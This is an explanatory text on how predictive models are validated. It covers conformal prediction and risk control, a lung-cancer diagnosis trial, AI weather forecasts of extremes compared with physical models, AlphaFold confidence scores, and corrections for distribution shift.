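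The "+ 1" in the formula for k matters most in small samples. With ten calibration cases, the formula sets the threshold at the tenth smallest score, which covers a new case 91 percent of the time. The ninth smallest score covers nine of the ten calibration cases, but it would cover a new case only 9 times in 11, or 82 percent of the time. With eight cases or fewer, k is larger than n, and the program has to return every possible answer.

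The proof makes no assumption about how the model works or about the laws behind the data. But the model must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set. If a developer uses that set to choose between two models, the guarantee no longer holds, for the same reason that reusing a test set overstates accuracy. The guarantee also fails when new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases, although weighted versions of the method can correct for some known changes.

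### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 90 percent figure is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, but a hospital has only one calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually easy cases, the threshold will be too low for every later patient.

Statisticians can calculate how much this matters. If the cases are independent draws from one population and there are no ties, the true coverage for a given calibration set follows a *beta distribution* with parameters k and n + 1 − k. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, its standard deviation is

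√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2))

At a 90 percent target, the standard deviation of true coverage across calibration sets is 3.0 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and 0.95 points with 999. With 99 cases, about 19 in 20 calibration sets give a true coverage between 83 and 95 percent.

A hospital that wants more assurance can choose a stricter threshold. If it takes the 95th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th, its true coverage will be at least 90 percent for about 97 percent of calibration sets, but the sets of answers will be larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this stronger guarantee needs independent cases, whereas exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage.

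### Coverage for a population, not for each patient

The guarantee is also an average over patients, so coverage can be much lower in a group of hard cases. A patient would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly the same features. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind without further assumptions. As Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues restate the result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), when features vary continuously, a method that guarantees such coverage for every possible population must produce intervals of infinite average length.

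To see why, we can suppose that a method guarantees 90 percent coverage for every patient in every population. For any patient description x and any answer y, however absurd, we can imagine a second population that is identical to the real one, except that one member in a million has exactly the description x and the answer y. Practically nobody else matches x exactly, because features vary continuously, so y is the right answer for x in the second population. The method must therefore include y for x at least 90 percent of the time.

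A data set of 1,000 cases from the second population has a 99.9 percent chance of containing none of these special members. It then looks just like a data set from the real population, so the method must also include y for x at least 89.9 percent of the time on data from the real population. Making the special members rarer brings this figure arbitrarily close to 90 percent. The same argument applies to any y, so the method must include each possible answer about 90 percent of the time. It does no better than a program that ignores the data and returns every possible answer 90 percent of the time and nothing otherwise.

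This holds even if the real population is simple, because the data can't rule out the strange one. An analyst who assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes can get close to individual coverage with enough data, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Coverage for groups is easier to guarantee. The developer divides the cases into groups in advance and calculates a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration cases. The rank argument then applies within every group, but each group needs enough calibration cases. With 20 cases and a 90 percent target, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, and the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across calibration sets.

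The developer can also group cases by their correct answer. Overall coverage, like overall accuracy, can be high even if a program misses every tumour, because tumours are rare. To prevent this, the developer compares the score for "tumour" only with the scores of calibration cases that had tumours, and the score for "no tumour" only with the scores of those that didn't. On average, at least 90 percent of cases with tumours will then have "tumour" in their prediction sets.

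If nobody knows in advance which groups will matter, a developer can raise the overall target instead. At 99 percent coverage, the sets omit the right answer in at most 1 percent of all cases. Even if every miss fell in one group making up a tenth of the population, that group would still have at least 90 percent coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this solution trivial, because it makes all the sets larger without identifying which cases are hard.

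### When the sets are too large to use

A valid set may still be useless. A doctor learns nothing from a set that contains both "tumour" and "no tumour". The guarantee holds even for a model that scores labels at random. With ten possible labels and a 90 percent target, such a model's sets will contain about nine labels on average.

The limit on coverage partly answers this objection. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the sets are hardly larger than necessary with that model and score. If they are still too large, the model is not accurate enough for smaller sets at that level of reliability. An overconfident model would have given a single answer, and the user would not have seen the problem.

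A large set can also result from a poor choice of score. If the score is the plain error, every interval has the same width, so the intervals for easy cases are wider than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. Developers also need to report set sizes, because coverage alone won't reveal a bad choice.

### Controlling other kinds of error

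Missing the right label isn't always the error that matters. A scan may show several abnormalities, and a radiologist may want to limit the share of them that a program leaves off its list. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the method to such losses. Let λ be a setting that makes the list longer as it increases, R(λ) the average loss on the n calibration cases, and B the largest possible loss. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

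n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term counts the new case as having the worst possible loss. With 99 cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 10 percent, the program may omit an average of at most 9.1 percent of the abnormalities in each calibration scan. The expected share it omits from a new scan is then at most 10 percent. If each case has only one right label, the rule allows nine misses in 99 cases, which gives the 90th smallest score again.

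The proof requires that the loss never rise as λ increases. A loss based on omitted abnormalities meets this requirement, because a longer list can't omit more of them. But the share of wrong entries can rise as the list grows. If the first entry is right, the second wrong and the third right, this share goes from zero to a half and then down to a third. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that when the loss can rise with λ, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

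*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any higher one. This replacement never rises as the setting increases, so the guarantee holds, but it can force a very cautious choice if the original loss fluctuates a lot. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies instead on *stability*, meaning that adding one case to the data hardly changes the outcome of the developer's choice. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) deals with a similar difficulty in systems that take actions, where raising λ changes which actions the system tends to choose and may raise or lower the expected loss.

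### Deciding when to abstain

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off and passes the other cases to a person. The user needs to know how often the system's answers are wrong, and ordinary coverage doesn't measure that. Suppose a system with two possible labels returns both in 800 of 1,000 cases and a single label in the other 200. If 50 of the single labels are wrong, coverage is 95 percent, but a quarter of the single-label answers are wrong.

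The error rate among answered cases may go up or down as the cut-off rises, so the basic form of conformal risk control doesn't apply. *Learn-then-Test*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, works for any loss because it treats the choice of a setting as a series of statistical tests. For each candidate setting, the developer calculates how likely the observed results would be if the true error rate were at the limit. If they would be very unlikely, the developer accepts the setting as safe.

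For example, a developer wants at most 5 percent of answers to be wrong, and accepts a 5 percent chance of choosing a cut-off that breaks this limit. The developer lists the cut-offs from strictest to most lenient before testing them on 1,000 independent questions.

| Confidence cut-off | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
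| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 36 | 4.5% | 29% |

The developer works down the list and stops at the first cut-off for which the chance in the last column is above 5 percent. The cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.90 pass, and 0.80 fails. Its observed error rate is below the limit, but 36 errors in 800 answers could easily come from a system with a true error rate of 5 percent or slightly more. The developer therefore chooses 0.90, and with this cut-off the system will answer about 60 percent of questions.

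Testing several cut-offs would normally raise the chance of a false pass, but the fixed order prevents this. To accept any unsafe cut-off, the developer must first accept the strictest unsafe one on the list, and that happens at most 5 percent of the time. If the settings have no natural order, the developer can divide the 5 percent among them, which makes each test harder to pass.

### Use with language models

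On multiple-choice questions, a language model's probabilities for the options can serve as scores, and split conformal prediction works as it does for any classifier. Free-form questions have no list of possible answers, so developers can ask the model the same question several times and give better scores to answers that appear more often.

Errors that a model repeats every time are a serious problem for this approach. Tan and colleagues found that such errors remained common as models grew. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample on 12 percent of questions, the right answer to those questions never appears and gets the worst possible score. At a 90 percent target, the threshold will usually be the worst possible score too, so the set has to include every conceivable answer. A developer who returns only sampled answers can't reach 90 percent coverage.

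In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a different approach, in which a program splits a reply into separate claims, scores the model's confidence in each, and deletes those below a cut-off. The program uses calibration cases to choose a cut-off so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is correct. On factual questions and mathematics problems, they reported that the method guaranteed correctness with 80 to 90 percent probability and kept most of the original text. A program that deletes every claim makes no errors, so the risk with this method is a reply that is too short, rather than a set that is too large.

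These guarantees apply to questions like those in the calibration set. If a developer chose the cut-off using short factual questions, the guarantee doesn't cover legal advice.

### A trial on lung-cancer slides

In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to microscope slides of lung tumours. Their system, TRUECAM, classifies a patient's cancer as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. If the prediction set contains both, the system abstains and a pathologist decides. TRUECAM also replaces the last layer of the network with an approximate Gaussian process and discards parts of the slide that don't help to tell the two types apart.

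The main data were 941 slides, one per patient, from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. Zhang and colleagues used 100 patients for calibration and 89 for testing, and averaged the results over 20 trained models with 500 random splits each. The repetition is important because coverage measured on one split of so few patients varies by chance. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the size of this variation for finite calibration and test sets. For one split of this size and a 95 percent target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, even if the method works perfectly.

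At that target, TRUECAM misdiagnosed fewer than 4 of the 89 patients and abstained on about 15, while the original network misdiagnosed 14. Abstention accounted for only part of the improvement, because the changes to the model raised accuracy from 84 percent to about 90 percent, which would leave roughly nine errors without any abstention. Pathologists would therefore review about 15 cases to prevent about five further errors.

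At a 99 percent target, only about 1 percent of all patients got a wrong diagnosis, but the system gave far fewer definite diagnoses. With 100 calibration patients, k is 0.99 × 101, rounded up to 100, so the threshold depends only on the patient with the largest score. Zhang and colleagues report that their network, before they added the step that discards parts of the slide, gave a correct single diagnosis to seven more patients than dropout sampling did, an increase of 23.4 percent. That implies about 37 correct single diagnoses among the 89 patients, so the system abstained on more than half. Of the definite diagnoses, 1.9 percent were wrong, which is higher than the 1 percent for all patients because abstentions don't count as errors.

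A better model reduced the number of abstentions without changing the target. In a second archive, with 316 test patients, the same network gave about 30 more patients a correct single diagnosis at the 99 percent target than dropout sampling did. This was an increase of 84 percent, but still only about a fifth of the patients received a correct single diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues calculated a new threshold for this archive from 100 of its own patients. The good coverage there shows that a hospital can adapt the method with local cases, but not that a threshold from one hospital will work at another.

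They also tested what happens when someone submits a slide of healthy lung tissue by mistake. When half the slides were healthy, coverage fell to 47.7 percent, against a target of 95 percent. The prediction sets still covered about 95 percent of the cancer slides, but they covered none of the healthy ones because neither label is right for healthy tissue.

A filter that removed 98 percent of the healthy slides brought coverage back up to 93.1 percent, but it also rejected 13.1 percent of the cancer slides. Zhang and colleagues then used conformal risk control to make the sets larger, so that better coverage of cancer slides would make up for the healthy ones that got through. This kept average coverage close to 95 percent, but every healthy slide that passed the filter still got a wrong answer. The adjustment also depends on calibration slides whose mix of healthy and cancerous tissue is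 similar to that of the slides the hospital will receive.

TRUECAM had the opposite problem with TITAN, a large pathology model whose most likely label was wrong for fewer than 5 percent of patients in the second archive. Always returning that label would have exceeded the 95 percent coverage target, so conformal prediction returned some empty sets. A hospital can avoid this by replacing each empty set with the most likely label, which can only raise coverage.

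Zhang and colleagues write the coverage guarantee as if it applied to each patient's slide, but it applies only on average. Vovk, Lei and Wasserman proved that the stronger guarantee is impossible without further assumptions. To assess fairness, Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy and prediction set size between groups defined by sex and race. The differences were mostly smaller with TRUECAM, but similar set sizes don't guarantee similar coverage. The team has not yet tested the system with pathologists, who would have to review the cases on which it abstains and could overrule its definite diagnoses.

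## What do AI weather forecasts and protein structure predictions show?

Weather forecasting allows the clearest comparison between physical and learned models, because both predict the same atmosphere and forecasters can score them against the same later observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run both kinds operationally since 2025. Its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) solves equations for air, heat and moisture on a grid. Its learned models, called AIFS, use the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then repeat the step with each prediction as the next input to forecast up to 15 days ahead.

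### Reference data that contain physics

Developers of weather models split their data by date. They typically train a model on the years from 1979 to 2017 and test it on a later year. If they shuffled the days instead, many test days would be next to training days, and the test would be too easy.

Most of the data come from a *reanalysis*. To make one, a weather centre runs a physical model over past decades and repeatedly corrects it towards measurements from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. The model estimates conditions where there are no measurements. The most widely used reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5, which has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres.

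Learned weather models therefore still depend on physical models. They learn from a physical model's output, and most also start each forecast from such output. ECMWF states that it did not train the current AIFS ensemble directly on any observations. Developers often score the forecasts against this kind of output too, using either a reanalysis or an operational *analysis*, a weather centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at the start of a forecast.

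The choice of reference can change how two forecasts compare. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports that in the first days of a forecast, the learned ensemble can look worse than the IFS ensemble when scored against IFS analyses, but not when scored against stations and weather balloons. The analyses probably share some of the IFS forecasts' errors, which would make IFS look better than it is. Similarly, *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that the finer-grid version of two learned models seemed worse at wind and temperature about 1.5 kilometres up when scored against analyses, but much better when scored against observations.

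Station data have their own errors. A thermometer in a valley measures one point, while a forecast gives an average over a grid cell many kilometres wide, so the two can differ even when both are accurate.

### Scoring an ensemble

Weather services issue *ensembles*, sets of perhaps 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or use different random numbers. If 15 of 50 members predict rain, the stated chance is 30 percent. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) grades the whole ensemble against the value y that later occurs:

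CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the share of members at or below x, and the bracketed term is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For any one threshold x, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question of whether the outcome will be at or below x. The CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds. It can also be written as

CRPS = (average distance from a member to y) − ½ · (average distance between two randomly drawn members)

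For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the score is simply the size of the error. Lower scores are better.

Suppose three members predict 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the temperature is 21. The members miss by 1.67 degrees on average, and half the average distance between them is 0.89. The score is the difference, 0.78, and lower is better. A tighter ensemble of 19.9, 20 and 20.1 would score worse, at 0.96. If the temperature had been 20, the tighter ensemble would have scored 0.02 and the wider one 0.44. A narrow ensemble therefore scores better only if its members are usually close to the truth.

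Forecasters also compare the spread with the actual error, as Furlong and colleagues did for their heat-flux models. The *spread-skill ratio* is the members' standard deviation divided by the typical error of the ensemble's mean, and a value below one means the ensemble is overconfident. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratio for the 2022 IFS ensemble's temperatures near the ground was 0.65 to 0.7 at short range and about 0.88 after five days.

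The AIFS ensemble has the opposite fault at higher altitudes, where its spread is too large. Lang and Magnusson suspect this is because AIFS uses the same variations in starting conditions as IFS, even though AIFS has smaller forecast errors.

An ensemble can pass the spread-skill check and still be wrong about extremes. After Wessel and colleagues statistically corrected the IFS ensemble, its spread-skill ratio was close to one, but it predicted about 1.4 times as many heat records as occurred.

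### From GraphCast to daily forecasts

In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its learned model GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single forecast, a high-resolution IFS run called HRES, on about 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. DeepMind had trained GraphCast to minimise squared error, which blurs forecasts. If a cold front has an even chance of arriving, and the temperature will be 20 degrees if it does and 30 if it doesn't, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 25 degrees, even though neither outcome produces that temperature.

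GenCast, also from DeepMind, avoids this by generating an ensemble of separate forecasts. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) reported in *GenCast* that the model beat the ECMWF ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets and took eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast. However, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) notes that the GenCast team scored its own model against ERA5 and the ECMWF ensemble against ECMWF's analysis. This is common practice, meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two data sets, but it means that the two tests were not quite identical.

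ECMWF put a single-forecast version of AIFS into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS typically reduces errors by 5 to 15 percent several days ahead. Its precipitation forecasts are about 10 percent better, which gives an extra half day to a day of warning. Lang and Magnusson compared the two ensembles over the year to February 2025, a period after the training data ends. Against station data, AIFS predicted temperature better at all lead times and precipitation better in the first half of the forecast, but it predicted wind speed near the ground less well. ECMWF's advisory committee later judged that AIFS predicted wind better too, with larger gains over flat terrain.

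AIFS does less well on the intensity of storms. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 millimetres of precipitation in 24 hours to parts of the Alps. The AIFS and IFS ensembles both gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the largest amounts, AIFS more than IFS. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than IFS but underestimates their intensity. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports an average wind speed error of almost −29 knots for 2025. It attributes the error to the coarse grid, which can't resolve the inner part of a cyclone, and to the smoothing that comes from training on single forecasts. ECMWF has developed a separate learned correction that reduces this bias.

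The American weather agency NOAA began running learned global models operationally in December 2025. It reported that its learned ensemble stayed skilful for 18 to 24 hours longer than its physical one. Its single-forecast model, like AIFS, improved forecasts of cyclone tracks but made intensity forecasts worse.

AIFS has sometimes done better in heatwaves. In the western European heatwaves of May and June 2026, the AIFS ensemble gave the stronger signal five to eight days ahead. ECMWF does not yet know whether the ensemble predicted the weather pattern better or only the temperatures near the ground.

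### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Unprecedented weather is rare, so errors in forecasting it barely change a model's average score. For *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke a local record. They defined the records separately for each land grid cell and calendar month, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, roughly the period on which developers had trained the AI models. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent events is far smaller, because a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

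Zhang and colleagues tested three learned models that issue single forecasts: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The learned models mostly beat HRES across all days, but on record-breaking events HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with its largest advantage at short lead times. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data.

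Wessel and colleagues object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimize squared error forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one of them. If the record is 38 degrees and temperatures of 34 and 40 are equally likely, the model forecasts 37, which is below the record, even though there is a 50 percent chance of a new record.

The growing errors don't require a cap either. Suppose a model forecasts the mean perfectly, its forecasts explain 90 percent of the variance in temperature, and everything follows a bell curve. Its forecasts will average 9 degrees above normal for days that are 10 degrees above normal, and 18 for days that are 20 above. The shortfall doubles because hotter days exceed their forecasts by more, on average.

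Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. HRES was still better at separating record cases from others after they shifted each model's forecasts by a common multiple of the forecasts' standard deviation, which should offset some of the smoothing.

The fairest test compares one ensemble with another. Wessel and colleagues did this for heat on land in 2022, using WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext2, a newer DeepMind model. The table shows improvements over the uncorrected IFS ensemble at a lead time of three days. The last column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

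| Ensemble | Improvement in CRPS, all temperatures | Improvement in Brier score, heat records | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | – | 39–45% |
| IFS, statistically corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

Both learned ensembles also predicted records at about the right rate. Records occurred almost one and a half times as often as the uncorrected IFS ensemble predicted. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any IFS member had predicted, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier.

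These figures use ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference, and the ranking is less clear with ERA5. The two data sets disagree about which events were records. ERA5 has 622,799 for 2022 and the operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2 lost most of their advantage, and IFS predicted records better at some lead times. In a test on 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat IFS when ERA5 was the reference but came last when the operational analysis was used instead. A learned model reproduces the biases of its training data, so it scores best against a reference that shares them.

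Station measurements are the better way to settle the comparison. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext2 improved the Brier score for record temperatures by 10 percent at 72 hours and 19 percent at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7 and 16 percent. The learned ensembles still have room for improvement, since 50 to 52 percent of the record temperatures at stations were hotter than every ensemble member, compared with 62 to 63 percent for IFS.

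The newer learned ensembles were better for heat than the physical ensemble of the time. The evidence comes from one year and does not cover cold or wind, and ECMWF has since refined the grid of its physical ensemble. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a failure to extrapolate. Physics World reports that the original study's team is now testing learned ensembles too.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

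A local record isn't necessarily new to a model, because a temperature that London has never had may be common in Madrid. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a stricter test, in which they controlled what the model had learned from. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on several versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

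- the full data;
- the data without any moment at which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the samples and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
- the data without a random quarter of the samples, but with all the strong cyclones kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only, or in the North Atlantic only.

The researchers trained each of the five versions five times from different random weights, giving 25 models. They tested these models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, which is about Category 5 in ERA5.

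The models trained on the full data predicted these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength, and removing a random quarter of the data made little difference. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted almost no pressures below 980 hectopascals. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. They forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the output indicated an error.

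Global accuracy scores didn't reveal the failure, because all the models forecast ordinary weather about equally well. The random control rules out a simple shortage of data as the cause.

The models did better if they had learned from strong cyclones in another ocean. Models whose training data left out strong storms only in the western Pacific still predicted many storms there with pressures well below 970 hectopascals. Deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics didn't help, although they were in all the training sets. These systems draw their energy from a different source than tropical cyclones do, and their winds and pressures are related differently. FourCastNet seems able to transfer what it learned between places, but only for storms that work in the same way. This may also explain why learned models can forecast record heat, since similar heatwaves have usually happened somewhere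 else.

Sun and colleagues tested one older model that issues single forecasts. Nobody has published the same experiment on the newest ensembles. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 178 real cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, but removed nothing from the training data. For about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, the model behind WeatherNext2 gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did. But it underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate range, while IFS was closer to the reference. Part of the cause is the training data, ERA5, which underestimates the strongest cyclone winds.

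Better data may correct this. DeepMind trained a newer model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on a database of historical cyclones as well as global analyses. According to the abstract reposted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, the model's forecasts of track, intensity and size had an average lead-time advantage of a day or more over leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025.

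### Protein structures and blind competitions

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called *residues*, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists determine the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, which can take months or years. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a competition held every two years since 1994, tests methods for predicting the shape. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or soon will, but have not published. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. No team can have trained on the answers or adjusted its method after seeing its score.

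In the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of atoms along the chain's backbone with a median error of about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom. The next best team's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold also gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called *pLDDT*. It is a prediction of the residue's lDDT, a score that assessors can calculate only once they have the measured structure. They take the distances from the residue to its neighbours in the measured structure and calculate the share that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The lDDT is the average of these four shares, so shares of 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent give a score of about 84.

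John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind checked the confidence score on 10,795 protein chains published after AlphaFold's training data. The best-fitting line was

actual lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so the stated confidence was almost exactly right on average. The correlation for individual chains was 0.76, which means that confidence accounted for a little under 60 percent of the variation in accuracy. A biologist can trust the average more than any single prediction.

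The measured structures are themselves models fitted to experimental data, much as a reanalysis is. In 2024, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues therefore compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with the experimental data for 102 crystals. Where AlphaFold was most confident, with a pLDDT above 90, its errors were about twice those of good experimental structures. About a tenth of these predictions had errors too large for detailed work such as drug design.

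Some errors arise because the question has more than one right answer. In 2022, Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 proteins that switch between two stable shapes. In 94 percent of its predictions, it found one shape and missed the other, yet its confidence was moderate to high for 74 percent of the residues that change. A high score therefore doesn't show that the predicted shape is the only one, though a low score is still a useful warning, because confidence is much lower for proteins with no stable shape. The pLDDT is also a local measure, so two halves of a protein can each have a high score and still be at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold therefore reports a separate estimate of that error.

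Newer models also predict how a protein binds to a small molecule, such as a drug. Matthew Masters and colleagues changed the amino acids that hold the molecule in place, so that the molecule should no longer bind there. Several models, including AlphaFold 3, still often put it in its original position. They had apparently learned where such molecules usually sit rather than what holds them there. An ordinary test on natural proteins would not have shown this.

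CASP16, held in 2024, is the latest round with published assessments. Its assessors considered the prediction of single protein domains (compact units that fold on their own) nearly solved, because at least one team got the overall fold right for every domain. Complexes of several proteins were much harder. More than 30 percent of these targets were very difficult, and each team got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right. The hardest included antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize. One team got over 60 percent of these right without relying mainly on AlphaFold. Several teams generated good predictions but failed to rank them first, so their confidence scores were less reliable than their best structures. Predictions of RNA structures also remained much less accurate.

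### Conditions that made validation work

Both fields have plenty of outcomes to check predictions against. ECMWF runs AIFS four times a day and can check each forecast at thousands of stations. Neighbouring days and places have similar weather, but a year of ordinary temperatures is still enough to detect a small improvement. A year isn't enough for the most violent weather, since ERA5 contains only 20 storms in six years that met Sun and colleagues' definition of Category 5. CASP has far fewer targets than a weather service has forecasts, but developers can also test on the thousands of new protein structures that laboratories publish every year.

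The checks are also quick or blind, and often both. Nobody can train a model on next week's weather, and forecasters learn within 15 days whether a forecast was right. CASP has to make its tests blind by keeping the measured structures secret for a few months. Its targets are still not a random sample of proteins, because a laboratory must have chosen to measure each structure and succeeded.

The system being predicted is stable, too. The laws that govern air and amino acids don't change, and the climate warms slowly enough for developers to retrain their models. But the data a learned model receives can change suddenly. When ECMWF prepared an upgrade of IFS for May 2026, it found that the existing AIFS ensemble did worse when started from the new version's output. ECMWF fine-tuned a new version of AIFS on trial data from the upgraded IFS and put both upgrades into operation on the same day.

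## What can be concluded when deployment differs from the test data?

ECMWF could adapt AIFS before its input data changed because ECMWF was making the change itself. Most developers get less warning. A hospital may buy a different scanner, or a company may sell its model to customers unlike the people in its test set. How much the old test results still prove depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

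In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. For example, a hospital may start treating more elderly patients, while patients with any given set of features remain as likely to have a tumour as before.

In *label shift*, some outcomes become more or less common, but the cases with each outcome look the same as before. For example, more patients have influenza in winter than in summer, but influenza causes the same symptoms in both seasons.

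In *concept shift*, the relation between input and outcome changes. For example, after a new treatment arrives, patients survive more often than earlier patients with the same test results. Real changes often combine all three kinds of shift.

### Correcting for a different mix of cases

Suppose a classifier is right for 95 percent of patients in group A and 70 percent in group B. If group A makes up 90 percent of cases, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 percent. If group A makes up half of cases, overall accuracy falls to 82.5 percent, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged.

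A developer can calculate the second figure from the original test by weighting each case by its group's share in deployment divided by that group's share in the test set. If the test set has 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, the weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. The 855 right answers in group A then count as 475 and the 70 in group B as 350, for a total of 825 out of 1,000.

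Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on only 100 patients. The margin of error grows from 1.6 to about 4.5 points. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which gives 360 here instead of 1,000. Reweighting also requires that the test set contain some patients from group B, that the developer know the new shares, and that accuracy within each group stay the same. If the new hospital's group B patients are sicker than those in the test, the corrected figure will still be too high.

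Label shift allows a similar correction. Suppose a classifier finds 90 percent of tumours and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy scans. If 10 percent of scans show a tumour, two thirds of the flagged scans are real cases. If 1 percent do, only 15 percent are. A hospital can estimate how common tumours have become without confirming the classifier's results on new scans. If the classifier now flags 7 percent of scans, the share with tumours is about (0.07 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2.4 percent. This works only if the classifier's two error rates haven't changed.

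### Weighted conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, so covariate shift can reduce its coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee by giving each calibration case the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x in deployment) / (frequency of x in the calibration data)

For a new input x, the program calculates each calibration case's share of the total weight:

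share of case i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

The new case also has a share. Nobody knows its right answer yet, so the program treats its score as the worst possible. The threshold is the lowest score for which the cases scoring at or below it have a combined share of at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1), which gives the ordinary method.

Average coverage is then at least 1 − α, provided that the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed and the developer knows the weights, at least up to a common factor. The calibration data must also come from a population that includes every kind of input found in deployment, a condition statisticians call *overlap*. The weather model trained on data without strong cyclones shows what can happen without overlap.

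If the calibration data and deployment overlap little, the prediction sets become very large. Suppose 99 of 100 calibration cases come from group A and one from group B, but the groups are equally common in deployment. The single B case then gets as much weight as all the A cases together. A new B case gets the same weight, so it holds a third of the total. The calibration cases hold only the other two thirds, which is less than a 90 percent target, so the program returns every possible answer.

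Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test cases, so they knew the true weights. Across 5,000 random splits with a 90 percent target, the ordinary method's average coverage was 90.2 percent without the shift and 82.2 percent with it. The weighted method raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8 percent, but coverage varied more between splits because the effective sample was smaller.

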